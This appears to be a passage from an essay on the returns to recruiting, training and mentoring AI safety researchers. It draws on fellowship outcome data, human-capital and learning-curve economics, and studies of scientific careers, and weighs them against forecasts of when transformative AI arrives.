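McAleese lists only 105 people at these four companies, including 25 at OpenAI, where Olson counted around 200. Using Olson's figure for all four would raise McAleese's total to nearly 1,370, but according to the summary, the column does not define safety work. BlueDot's figure is also hard to reconcile with McAleese's. If nearly 1,000 of its former students work full time in the field, either they make up most of the field or BlueDot counts jobs that McAleese leaves out.

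One reader thought McAleese's curves were starting to flatten. McAleese replied that he had collected the data in September, before all of the year's new organizations had appeared. Growth in the number of people who want to join has not slowed. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd reported that applications for MATS fellowships were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the amount of research talent at work was growing only 1.25-fold. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that fellowships will train about 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026, more than McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier.

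### How much of the growth recruiters caused

A field can grow quickly even if its recruiters achieve little. The success of large language models made many people curious and worried about AI, and some would have entered safety work without any outreach. 80,000 Hours attributes part of the growth since 2017 to this interest, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without active recruiting and training.

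The best evidence for that view is Coefficient Giving's survey. When asked to list their four main influences, 60 percent of respondents named a program or organization that the funder supported. Bergal points out that some respondents came through capacity-building organizations, and that people may have thought of Coefficient Giving's grantees because the funder was asking. The answers also mostly describe career changes between 2020 and 2022, before the surge of public interest in AI.

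An important influence on someone may also have made no difference to whether they joined the field. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, credits his entry into the field to a Harry Potter fan novel, a summer camp, a student group at Cambridge and a call with 80,000 Hours, among other things. If every program on such a list counts him as a success, the field has still gained only one researcher.

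The field's growth rate is a poor measure of the return on recruiting. Suppose 10 percent of researchers leave each year and a fifth of the field's labor goes into recruiting. To grow by 21 percent a year, the field needs newcomers equal to 31 percent of its workforce. If recruiting causes a third of those arrivals, each researcher-year spent on it brings in about 0.5 people. If it causes a tenth, the figure is about 0.16. The first return is well above *h* + *d* on both Ord's forecast (0.145) and Greenblatt's (about 0.23). The second is barely above it on Ord's and well below it on Greenblatt's.

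Outside interest also weakens compounding. Suppose a field of 1,000 people gains 200 a year. If existing members recruit all 200, adding one person today means almost nine more members after twelve years at that rate of growth. If 150 of the 200 would have joined because of the news anyway, it means fewer than two.

Bergal thinks that many of the people AI safety organizations are now hiring for research or policy would achieve more by founding or joining capacity-building groups. 80,000 Hours reports that leaders across the field broadly agree. Both have a stake, since Bergal's team gave more than $150 million to capacity building in 2025 and 80,000 Hours does that work itself. They may still be right about particular jobs, because few qualified people apply for them. But when fellowships already turn away most applicants, attracting more beginners is unlikely to repeat the returns of ten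 years ago.

### Dilution and recruits who speed up AI

MATS has summarized three common criticisms of fast growth. Programs may produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs, fill the field with naive or overly deferential people, and train some who go on to make AI more capable. MATS considers all three concerns real and important.

Its reply about jobs is that some of its former fellows have started projects that attract funding and hire others. That helps only if the new projects have someone to lead them. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a shortage of senior researchers to supervise beginners was making organizations extremely selective. Sam Holton likewise thinks the number of good research leads largely determines how many people the field can absorb. An experienced scientist who joins the field may therefore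 be worth several promising students.

Newcomers can also make existing members less productive, because a larger group spends more time on communication and coordination. Cotton-Barratt's model left this out, as he acknowledged two years after publishing it. He suggested that some problems may need as many well-placed people as possible and few others. For those problems, a recruiter can limit dilution by choosing carefully whom she approaches.

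Bad publicity can do more lasting damage. Cotton-Barratt imagines a movement of 10,000 people that is on its way to a million. A controversial stunt brings in 300 people but permanently puts off 1 percent of those who might ever join. The movement gains a month of growth but ends up 10,000 people smaller. Twenty years after reaching full size, the movement has lost more than twice as much work from the stunt as it gained.

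80,000 Hours has seen recruiting do harm, but believes good outcomes are far more common. Most outreach prompts people to think more carefully about their careers, and one bad impression rarely puts someone off for good. It admits, however, that it is hard to survey the people who never joined, who would know whether a bad impression had put them off.

The charge that recruits speed up AI is more serious, because that would bring the deadline closer. A reader of Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* remarked that the central examples of founders from AI safety are the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind.

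One reply is that safety gains more from each person because it is so much smaller. If a program sent 100 people to the safety teams at Olson's four companies and another 100 to the rest of the staff, the safety teams would grow by 27 percent and the rest by less than 1 percent. Even if just a third of the other employees build models, the second 100 would still increase the number of model builders by only about 3 percent.

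This reply works for typical recruits, but not for the few who found a leading company. A slightly earlier deadline can also outweigh a large gain in people, because everyone already in the field loses time. With 1,000 researchers, attrition of 10 percent and a hazard rate of 4.5 percent, adding ten people raises the expected amount of research by 1 percent. If their arrival raised the hazard rate to 4.65 percent, that gain would disappear. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so a recruiter has to judge by what a person wants to work on and where she is likely to go.

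### Research that attracts researchers

A reader of Ord's essay pointed out in 2014 that interesting research draws people who are interested in it, while a movement that only talks about doing research will "attract people who like to talk about research."

Cotton-Barratt thought direct work was usually an inefficient way to build a movement, but made an exception for existential risk. In 2015, charities working on global poverty already had programs with proven results. People who wanted to reduce existential risk had much less to show, and he thought this was substantially limiting the attention the subject received. So he advised them to choose work that showed a credible way to help, even if other work would reduce the risk more in the short term.

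Recruitment through research changes the comparison between the two. Suppose a researcher-year of direct work also brings in *k* new people, through papers that impress students or through teaching. It is then worth 1 + *k*/(*h* + *d*) researcher-years, and recruiting is worth *g*/(*h* + *d*). Recruiting is better only if

*g* − *k* > *h* + *d*.

If one researcher-year in 17 attracts a new colleague, *k* is about 0.06. Direct research is then slightly better, given *g* = 0.2, *d* = 0.1 and Ord's hazard rate.

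The value of *k* varies greatly from person to person. An academic who runs a popular laboratory may attract and teach dozens of students while doing research. 80,000 Hours notes that one with little interest in mentoring will add few people, however good her papers are. Ord's reader concluded that an excellent AI researcher should probably do research, and that someone who is better at persuading people should recruit.

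## Training and mentoring as a return on labor

New recruits usually lack some of the skills they need, so they spend time learning and experienced people spend time teaching them. Economists treat this time as an investment. Becker (1975), in *Introduction to the First Edition*, defined "investments in human capital" as activities that affect people's future income "by increasing the resources in people." Becker counted enjoyment as a kind of income. Sailing mainly gives pleasure now, on-the-job training mainly raises later earnings, and college may do both.

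Becker pointed out in an article for the online economics library Econlib that nobody can separate people from their knowledge. A laboratory cannot sell a biologist's skill the way it can sell a microscope it no longer needs.

### How long to train before a deadline

Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, modeled how a person should divide her working life between learning and earning. A skill raises her pay in every year until she retires, though it loses some of its value each year. If *r* is the interest rate and *δ* the rate at which skills depreciate, a skill that adds one dollar a year to her pay is worth

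(1 − *e*^(−(*r* + *δ*)*n*))/(*r* + *δ*)

dollars when she has *n* years left to work. If *r* + *δ* is 5 percent, that comes to $17.30 with 40 years left and $4.40 with five. She should therefore study full time when she is young, then less and less, and hardly at all as retirement approaches.

A beginner also gives up less pay for an hour of study, because she could not have earned much in that hour. But in Ben-Porath's model she also learns less from it, because skill improves learning and earning to the same degree. The main reason to learn early is therefore to have more time to use the skill.

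For someone working on an existential risk, the deadline takes the place of retirement. Suppose a newcomer has *T* years left and spends the first *x* of them training full time, after which a year of her research is worth *w*(*x*). Her total output is *w*(*x*)(*T* − *x*), which is largest when

*w*′(*x*)/*w*(*x*) = 1/(*T* − *x*).

She should stop training when another month of it would raise her output by a smaller proportion than it would shorten her remaining time.

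Suppose, for example, that *w*(*x*) is √(1 + *x*), so that three years of training double the value of her work. With 12 years left, she should train for three years and four months. With five years left she should train for one, and with two years or less she should start research immediately.

If she knows only the hazard rate *h* at which the deadline arrives, the right-hand side becomes *h* + *d*, where *d* is the rate at which people leave. With *d* at 0.1, the best training period is about two and a half years if *h* is 0.045, Ord's rate, and 14 months if *h* is 0.13, in the middle of Greenblatt's range. If *h* is 0.4, the rate implied by the forecast of Lifland and colleagues, she should not train at all.

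A planner who can't tell which rate is right should lean toward the shorter training. Stopping after 14 months reduces the newcomer's expected output by less than 5 percent if Ord's rate is correct, while training for two and a half years reduces it by 45 percent if the rate is really 0.4.

Accumulated knowledge works in the opposite direction, because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Jones (2009) found in a large set of inventors that, over time, they had become older at their first invention, more specialized and more likely to work in teams. Inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge specialized more and relied more on teamwork, but they were hardly any older at their first invention. People seem to handle the extra knowledge partly by learning a narrower piece of their field. Jones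 argued that both longer education and narrower expertise leave each person less able to innovate.

*Against the Burden of Knowledge* objects that a discovery can make older knowledge unnecessary. To improve Copernicus's model, astronomers had to replace its circular orbits with ellipses, which did not require mastering the epicycles of the Ptolemaic system.

AI safety may be closer to this case than to Jones's inventors. ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine learning skills for AI safety, reports that leading techniques can become obsolete within months. A newcomer can then skip much of what her predecessors learned. But what she learns may also become obsolete, and in Ben-Porath's formula a higher *δ* is another reason to keep training short.

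### What a better teacher adds

The frequent success of leading scientists' students doesn't show that the teaching helped, because the best students tend to choose the best departments. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, avoided this problem by studying a political purge. In 1933 and 1934 the Nazi government dismissed 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors, most of them Jewish. Papers by those dismissed accounted for 47 percent of the field's citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 professors, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

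Most of the dismissed professors soon left the country and could no longer supervise their students. Universities took years to replace them. Waldinger studied 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics between 1923 and 1938, and compared how results changed in departments that had lost strong professors with how they changed elsewhere. This comparison is not distorted by lasting differences between departments or by national changes that affected every student in a given year. The table shows the estimated effect of raising a department's average faculty quality, measured by citations, by one standard deviation.

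| Outcome for the student | Average in the sample | Effect of better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24 percent | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19 percent | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30 percent | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, about half the average in each row. Some of the advantage may come from contacts and reputation, since a letter from a famous mathematician can help a student get a professorship regardless of what she has learned. Contacts are a less convincing explanation for citations that continued for decades. The study also compares stronger teachers with weaker ones, so it does not measure how much someone gains from being taught at all.

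Established scientists depend much less than students on the quality of their local colleagues. Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* used the same dismissals and found that the quality of the local faculty did not affect professors' productivity, although the quality of their coauthors did. An excellent researcher therefore seems to add more by working near students than by working near other professors, who can collaborate with her from a distance.

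Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, measured what those collaborators gain. They identified 112 eminent life scientists who had died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57, and compared 5,267 of their coauthors with similar scientists whose eminent coauthors had not died. After the death, the coauthors' output of papers, weighted by the standing of the journals, fell by 5 to 8 percent. The drop took three or four years to become clear, and their output never recovered.

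Coauthors who worked on the same topics as the dead scientist lost the most. Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the loss was greater when the scientist had sat on grant panels or was especially well connected. They concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas more than of favors.

The study is about coauthors, most of whom ran their own laboratories, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against reading it as evidence on mentoring. Only about 8 percent of the coauthors were former trainees, and their output fell no more than that of the others. But the result still affects how much a successful trainee is worth. The average star had 47 coauthors, and 5 to 8 percent of their combined output is as much as two to four of them produce. Counting only a trainee's own hours leaves this out. The omission is small for most trainees, but it could be large for the few who become leaders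 in their field.

### Mentoring as reproduction

A trainee can become a mentor herself, so mentors multiply roughly as animals do. How fast their numbers grow depends on how many successors each mentor leaves and how long those successors take to start mentoring.

Suppose a mentor supervises *m* people at once, each for *τ* years, and keeps this up for *A* years. She trains *mA*/*τ* people in all. If a share *q* of them go on to mentor, she leaves

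*R* = *qmA*/*τ*

successors. Let *G* be the generation length, the average time between her start as a mentor and theirs. The number of mentors is multiplied by *R* every *G* years, so its yearly growth rate *r* satisfies *e*^(*rG*) = *R*, which gives

*r* = ln(*R*)/*G*.

Suppose a mentor supervises two people at a time, each for a year, and does this for five years, training ten people in total. One in four becomes a mentor, so *R* is 2.5. On average, a trainee begins two and a half years after her mentor started mentoring, trains for one year, and does research for three more before mentoring anyone herself. The generation length is therefore 6.5 years, and the number of mentors grows at about 14 percent a year.

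| Change to the example | Successors per mentor | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.5 | 14 percent |
| Four trainees at a time instead of two | 5 | 25 percent |
| Half the generation length | 2.5 | 28 percent |
| One more year of study before mentoring | 2.5 | 12 percent |
| One in ten becomes a mentor instead of one in four | 1 | 0 |

Halving the generation length always doubles the growth rate. Doubling the number of trainees adds 11 percentage points to it, whatever the starting rate, and may lower the quality of supervision.

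If growth stops, the most likely reason is that too few trainees go on to mentor. In Waldinger's sample, 19 percent of the doctoral students later became full professors. If each professor trained ten doctoral students and a generation lasted 15 years, the number of professors would grow by only 4 percent a year. MATS says that 10 percent of its older alumni have founded organizations or teams in the field. If only founders became mentors, the mentors in the example would just replace themselves. Many people supervise without founding anything, so the share who mentor is probably higher.

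A deadline can arrive before trainees are ready to mentor others. If there is no deadline, the mentor in the example leaves 2.5 successors. With Ord's hazard rate, she can expect about 1.9 of them to start mentoring in time, and with a rate of 0.13, about 1.1. With a rate of 0.4, she can expect 0.2, so a planner who accepts that rate should value a trainee almost entirely for the research the trainee will do herself.

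A field could shorten the time between generations of mentors by letting people mentor after one year instead of three. But Waldinger's results suggest that if the new mentors are much weaker than the old ones, their students will be less likely to do important work or to become good mentors themselves.

### Why late arrivals can slow a project

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, described the short-run problem in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, though he admitted that this rule was a gross oversimplification.

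Brooks imagined a job that managers expect to take three people four months, or 12 person-months. The first quarter of the job takes two months instead of one. If the rest goes as planned, nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager hires two more people.

One of the original three has to spend the third month teaching the two new hires. The other two original members complete two person-months of work, leaving seven person-months for the final month, when the team of five can do only five person-months. Dividing the job among five people instead of three also wastes some finished work and requires more testing. Brooks concluded that the product would be as late as if the manager had hired nobody.

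Teaching alone does not produce that result. Five people could finish the remaining seven person-months of work in 1.4 months, for a total of 4.4 months, while the original three would have needed five months. The rest of the delay comes from dividing the work again and from coordination, which gets harder as a team grows. Three people form three pairs who may need to talk to each other, and five people form ten. Brooks's rule therefore applies most strongly to tightly connected work, such as a large computer program, and less to a field whose members study separate questions.

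Even if a newcomer works on separate questions, she has to make up for the time her teacher spends on her. Suppose she takes up half of an experienced researcher's time for six months, then works at 70 percent of that researcher's level. The teaching uses a quarter of a researcher-year, which she makes up in a little over four months. Taking her on therefore reduces the total research done if the deadline is less than about ten months away.

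Help from other staff can reduce the burden on mentors. MATS employs research managers who support fellows and mentors. In its winter 2023–24 program, the median mentor reported getting 10 percent more done because of the research managers. Mentors also thought their mentoring ability had improved by 18 percent on average, which would benefit later trainees.

### What AI safety programs report

MATS had trained more than 500 researchers by the time it announced its autumn 2026 program. In that announcement, MATS reported that 80 percent of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security. The fellowship lasts 10 or 12 weeks, and fellows can apply for an extension of six to 12 months. MATS reports that each cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so the typical mentor supervises one or two people at once.

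When raising money for 2026, Kidd estimated that each additional fellow would cost $40,800. That cost has probably risen since. In the winter 2027 program, MATS will pay a stipend of $6,400 a month and offer technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing. A fellow who used the full allowance would cost about $60,000 before housing and meals.

The 80 percent figure is hard to check, because people who have left a field are less likely to answer its surveys. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 post by utilistrutil, reports a survey answered by 72 alumni of the first four programs, 46 percent of the total. Of those who answered, 78 percent were doing alignment research. If everyone who didn't reply had left the field, the true share would be 36 percent. It is probably much closer to 78, but the survey doesn't establish how close.

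Fellows take longer to publish papers than to find jobs. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an internal MATS analysis, reports that 57 of the 75 fellows in the sixth cohort and its extension had at least one paper about two years after the program. In the ninth cohort, only 12 of 87 had one after about six months. It therefore seems realistic to expect a return on the training after about a year, although some fellows would have published without MATS.

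ARENA's latest course, held in May and June 2026, had 571 applicants. Of the 26 people who completed it, 12 already had a doctorate or were working on one. Their average rating of their own skill at testing language models rose from 3.7 out of ten before the course to 7.3 afterwards. For reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, the average rose from 3.0 to 6.0.

By the end of the course, six of the 26 had secured full-time jobs in AI safety or alignment. All six had received their offers before the course began, so a funder who counted jobs at the end would report six successes that the training didn't produce. Another six were applying for particular jobs, and ARENA credits the course with leading two of them to apply.

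ARENA's participants estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the material on their own. The course covered it in four weeks and used the fifth for projects, so it saved each person 5.6 weeks, or about 5,800 hours for the whole group. If running the course took 2,000 hours of staff time, and a participant's hour was worth half an instructor's, the time saved would be worth nearly one and a half times the staff time.

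That estimate assumes that participants would have finished the material without ARENA. One participant said the main benefit of the course was that they learned the material at all. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* reports that participants in TARA, a part-time program that teaches the same material in Saturday sessions, gave themselves a 42 percent chance of completing it alone. If most people would have given up, ARENA gives them skills they would otherwise lack, which is worth much more than saving them a few weeks.

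### Separating selection from training

A program that admits very capable applicants will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers. Many of those 120 people would have done well elsewhere.

The selection is far from perfect, however. MATS (2026) found that application information explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Applications may still be good at separating strong candidates from weak ones across the whole pool, because mentors rate only the people who are admitted, and differences among them are harder to detect.

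This weak relationship makes it possible to measure the program's effect. If applicants near the cutoff are nearly interchangeable, MATS can use the outcomes of those who just missed a place to estimate what would have happened to those who just got one. MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list in 2026. Comparing 60 of them with 60 fellows of similar promise would probably detect a 20-percentage-point difference in the share who entered the field, if there were one, but a ten-point difference could easily be chance. To detect the smaller difference, MATS would need to combine three or more cohorts. Choosing at random among applicants near the cutoff would be better still, and would more closely resemble the purge in Waldinger's study.

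Alumni's explanations suggest that training is only part of the benefit. In the 2025 survey by MATS, 32 people credited the program with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to the research a field can do, while a stronger résumé may only decide which of two capable people gets a job, although a trusted reference also helps employers choose better. The survey drew 123 replies, mostly from engaged alumni, and MATS regards the results as an upper bound on its impact.

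### The return on 1,000 hours

These figures can replace some of the guesses in the earlier mentoring project, in which 1,000 hours of experienced people's time trained one newcomer. Training a MATS fellow requires mostly money. If $100 could otherwise pay for an hour of experienced research, the $40,800 spent on each fellow is equivalent to 408 hours. Five hours a week from a mentor over 12 weeks adds 60 hours. Training a fellow therefore takes the equivalent of about 470 hours, so 1,000 hours would train about two.

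As before, a fellow who enters the field works 1,600 hours a year, starts after one year and leaves at a rate of 0.1. The other numbers are much less certain.

| Assumption | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fellows who work in the field | 36 percent | 60 percent | 80 percent |
| Share of those who would not have joined otherwise | 10 percent | 20 percent | 30 percent |
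| Value of their hours compared with a mentor's | 50 percent | 65 percent | 80 percent |
| **Hours returned for 1,000 used** | | | |
| Hazard rate of 0.045 | 370 | 1,580 | 3,900 |
| Hazard rate of 0.13 | 210 | 920 | 2,260 |
| Hazard rate of 0.4 | 70 | 320 | 790 |

Only the first row of assumptions comes from program data. The counterfactual shares and the relative value of a fellow's hours are guesses, and they account for most of the difference between the columns. Under the middle assumptions, the fellowship is a good investment at Ord's rate, slightly worse than direct research at 0.13, and a poor investment at 0.4. If a fellow costs $60,000 instead of $40,800, every return in the table falls by almost 30 percent.

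The table leaves out fellows who would have joined anyway but do better research because of the program. If the program made them 10 percent more productive for the rest of their careers, the middle returns would rise by 40 percent. At a hazard rate of 0.13, that would move the result from just below break-even to well above it. Given how much the students Waldinger studied gained from better teachers, 10 percent is plausible, but a fellowship lasts only three months, compared with about three years for a dissertation.

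The exchange rate between money and research hours matters even more than the skill gain. In a field with plenty of money and too few senior people, the $40,800 could not have bought 408 hours of good research, and the scarce resource a fellow uses is her mentor's time. On the middle assumptions, she returns the equivalent of about 750 of her mentor's hours at Ord's rate, 430 at 0.13 and 150 at 0.4. A mentor who spends only 60 hours on her gets back more than that in all three cases.

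## Learning by doing as a return on research

A researcher who spends a year recruiting or teaching gives up a year of her own work. If she spends it on research, she gets the results and also becomes better at research, without setting aside time to learn. Direct research is therefore partly an investment in her later work. The value of that investment depends on how quickly people improve with practice, which economists have measured mostly in factories.

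### The experience curve

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an airplane fell in a regular way as a plant built more of them. Each doubling of the number built so far cut the cost by about the same percentage. If the first unit costs *c*₁, the cost after *n* units is

*c*(*n*) = *c*₁*n*^(−*b*).

On an "80 percent curve," each doubling cuts the cost to 80 percent of what it was. The exponent *b* is 0.32, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8.

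Wright's hypothesis was about the average labor cost of all the planes built so far, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a 1967 review. If that average follows an 80 percent curve, the newest plane takes about 68 percent as much labor as the average one.

Learning curves for individuals were already familiar in Wright's time. But Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright deliberately avoided calling this result a learning curve and proposed three explanations for it.

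The economist Kenneth Arrow built a theory of economic growth on the same idea in 1962. Economists had usually attributed rising productivity to a trend over time. Arrow thought this amounted to admitting ignorance and gave governments nothing they could change. In his theory, productivity depends on experience, which he measured by total past investment.

### An 80 percent curve for a researcher

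A researcher's experience is easier to measure in hours than in units produced, because the units are not identical. On an 80 percent curve, her output per hour is proportional to *n*^0.32 after *n* hours of work. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 hours is three doublings, which raises her output per hour by 95 percent. The next 7,000 hours are less than one doubling and add only 22 percent.

If she works the same number of hours every year, her output per hour after *t* years grows at a rate of 0.32/*t*. The rate is 32 percent a year at the end of year one and 3.2 percent at the end of year ten. From the middle of the seventh year, money at 5 percent interest grows faster than her output per hour. Between years ten and twenty, her output per hour grows by 25 percent and the money by 63 percent.

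Skill therefore accumulates without compounding. Learning from finished results steepens the curve, because a better researcher finishes more of them and so learns faster. But her output per hour still grows at only 0.47/*t* a year, a rate that also shrinks toward zero. Steady exponential growth would require each doubling of finished work to halve the hours each result takes.

### How much of a research year is investment

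Suppose a researcher with *t* years of experience spends a year on something that teaches her nothing about research. She loses that year's results, and she is also a year behind on the curve for the rest of her career. Weighting the loss *s* years later by *e*^(−(*h* + *d*)*s*), the chance that it still matters, and dividing the total by her present yearly output gives

0.32*t*^(−0.32) × ∫ (*t* + *s*)^(−0.68) *e*^(−(*h* + *d*)*s*) d*s*,

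where *s* runs from zero to infinity. The table gives the result for an attrition rate of 0.1.

| Hazard rate | Value of a year's learning after 2 years of experience | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.045 (Ord) | 53 percent of the year's results | 17 percent |
| 0.13 (Greenblatt) | 39 percent | 11 percent |
| 0.4 (Lifland and colleagues) | 22 percent | 6 percent |

On Ord's forecast, a year of research by a near-beginner is worth about one and a half times its immediate results. Most of the extra value is gone once the researcher has ten years of practice, or if the deadline is close.

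The earlier test compared *g* with *h* + *d* and left learning out of both sides. Researchers learn by doing research, but recruits also improve after joining, so learning does not clearly favor either use of an hour.

Learning by doing does affect who should do work that teaches nothing, such as booking rooms for a conference. A researcher with ten years of experience gets 67 percent more done than one with two, so her time is worth 67 percent more if only this year's results count. Including the value of learning reduces the difference to 28 percent on Ord's forecast. Giving all the chores to junior researchers therefore has less of an advantage than this year's results suggest. Xu valued a beginner's hour above the beginner's current wage for a similar reason.

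### Nordhaus's objection

All these figures assume that practice causes the improvement. The economist William Nordhaus objected that experience curves confuse learning with technical progress from elsewhere.

Suppose better materials and machines cut a product's cost by 5 percent a year, while its makers learn nothing. Lower prices attract buyers, and production grows 10 percent a year. Total past output also grows 10 percent a year, so it doubles about every seven years, and cost falls 29 percent with each doubling. An economist who plots cost against total past output will find what looks like a learning curve, but a government that pays for extra production will not lower the cost any further.

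Including a time trend in the calculation, so that only improvement beyond the trend counts as learning, usually does not solve this problem. When production grows exponentially, the logarithm of past output rises in almost a straight line, just as time does, so researchers cannot tell from the data which of the two lowered the cost. The same problem arises in AI safety, where the technical staff has grown about 21 percent a year while computers, software and AI models have improved steadily.

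*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses World War II production to separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time. The US military ordered weapons because it needed them, whether or not they were getting cheaper, and its orders rose steeply and then fell, so past output and time moved differently. The paper draws on 152 monthly records of labor productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, along with unit costs for more than 500 products. It attributes about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to the time trend.

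That is a good answer to the claim that learning is an illusion, but it also supports Nordhaus's warning that simple curves exaggerate the effect of learning. If only half the improvement on the researcher's 80 percent curve comes from her own practice, the exponent falls to 0.16. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 hours then raises her output per hour by about 40 percent rather than 95 percent.

Lafond and colleagues also found that the effect varied greatly between products, and they could not separate the effect of practice from that of other things that grow with production, including deliberate research. They cite a study of the chemical industry in which costs followed experience most closely for products that had their own research projects. Some of what looks like learning by doing in a factory may therefore come from people whose job was to look for improvements.

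### Whether researchers follow the curve

A researcher's skill may not follow the same learning curve as a factory worker's, because a researcher is supposed to do something new each time instead of repeating a task. Scientists' publication records offer a partial test of this.

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. It measured a paper's impact by how many citations it had ten years after publication. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be her first, her last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

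Their model treats a paper's impact as *Q* × *p*, where *Q* is the scientist's ability to get the most out of a project and *p* is the project's potential, which is a matter of luck. For 95 percent of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, *Q* changed no more between the first and second halves of their work than chance would explain. So practice did little to improve these physicists' typical paper once they had started publishing.

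They did publish more. Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's total number of papers grew roughly as *t*^1.55 among those whose best paper had little impact and as *t*^2.05 among those whose best paper had the most. Doubling the length of a career raises yearly output by 46 percent in the low-impact group and slightly more than doubles it in the high-impact group, compared with 25 percent on an 80 percent curve. But senior physicists tend to have more students, grants and coauthors, which probably explains much of the difference.

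Writing more papers gives a scientist more chances of an important one, though the benefit depends heavily on *Q*. In the model, doubling a scientist's number of papers adds seven citations to her best paper if her *Q* is 1.2 and more than 50 if it is 10. If *Q* is as stable as it looks, choosing researchers with a high *Q* matters more than giving those with a low *Q* time to practice.

*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) confirms that a scientist's best papers can come at any point but finds that they tend to come close together. A researcher who has just published two excellent papers may be having a good spell that will end, so a planner should be careful about treating them as evidence of a permanent gain in skill. Incentives also affect when the best work appears. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found that the timing of the best paper was random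 in every group it tested except professors whose careers were aligned by the date they received tenure.

All the physicists in the main sample had stayed in the field for decades. This matters because less innovative scientists are more likely to stop publishing, according to research described in Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers*. The average among those who remain can therefore hold steady even while individuals become less innovative.

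Newer studies also find that output rises with experience while impact does not. In *Gender shapes the relationship between productivity and journal prestige in science* (2026), men's average output leveled off around the 12th year of their careers and women's around the 18th. The average impact of the journals they published in fell during the first few years and then stayed flat. A plateau at year 12 fits the 80 percent curve fairly well, since the curve predicts growth of only 2.7 percent a year by then, which is hard to see in a graph of paper counts.

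*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) comes closer to AI safety because it covers scientists during the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Scientists who had been publishing longer produced more work, but its impact was almost unrelated to their experience.

An AI safety team could measure its learning curve by recording how many hours each member spends on a standard task, such as testing a new model for a particular kind of deception. Comparing members with different amounts of experience in the same month would answer much of Nordhaus's objection, because they would have the same tools. The team would still have to allow for the possibility that its best people had stayed longest.

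### Whether experience makes researchers less original

Practice may also change the kind of work people do. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) summarizes a study in *Science* of 12.5 million scientists. The longer they had been publishing, the more often they connected ideas that nobody had put together before, and the less often they produced "disruptive" papers. A paper is disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests it has replaced that work.

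Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, found the same decline among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. Everyone in this group had stayed in science, so weaker scientists leaving cannot explain the decline. Those who kept moving into new fields did better throughout their careers. Late in their careers, they were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper as specialists were at the start of theirs. However, they published fewer papers, and Lin and colleagues did not show that moving between fields caused the difference in disruptiveness.

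The measure is in dispute. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects it, and *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) calls for researchers to reconsider what it shows about creativity. The studies therefore only moderately support the idea that experience makes people less original, but they give a planner who needs a completely new approach to a safety problem some reason to ask a newcomer as well as the most experienced person available.

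In *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) found that computer scientists cite work that is seven years old on average, compared with about 13 years in mathematics. They attribute this to how quickly methods change in computing. When methods change, some of a researcher's experience stops being useful, but she also has something new to learn, so she may improve quickly again for a few years.

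### Learning by a person, a team and a field

The evidence that practice causes improvement is clearest for individuals. Psychologists have timed people as they practice tasks such as rolling cigars or reading upside-down text, and the times fall along a power curve much like Wright's. Getting faster does not lead people in these experiments to practice more, so Nordhaus's objection does not apply.

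A team can learn things that no single member knows, such as who should check whose code. It can also pass on what its members learn. Economists documented workers on one shift at an automobile plant learning from those on another. During World War II, the rate at which ships became cheaper to build varied more between shipyards than between types of ship within the same yard. Lafond and colleagues take this as evidence that management matters. Two safety teams with equally experienced members may therefore improve at very different speeds.

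Gains from better equipment are easy to mistake for team learning. Thompson collected better data on the equipment in the American yards that built Liberty ships, a type of cargo vessel, during World War II, and found that most of the gain in labor productivity came from that equipment. Economists had long attributed the ships' falling cost mostly to experience. Similarly, a research team that doubles its output in three years may have become more skilled or just bought more computers.

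A field learns when its teams learn from one another. Economists found that memory chip makers benefited a lot from other companies' experience, even in other countries, while wartime shipyards learned only a little from each other. Research results are easier to share than shipbuilding skills because researchers publish them, but the knack of getting a difficult experiment to work often stays with the team that developed it.

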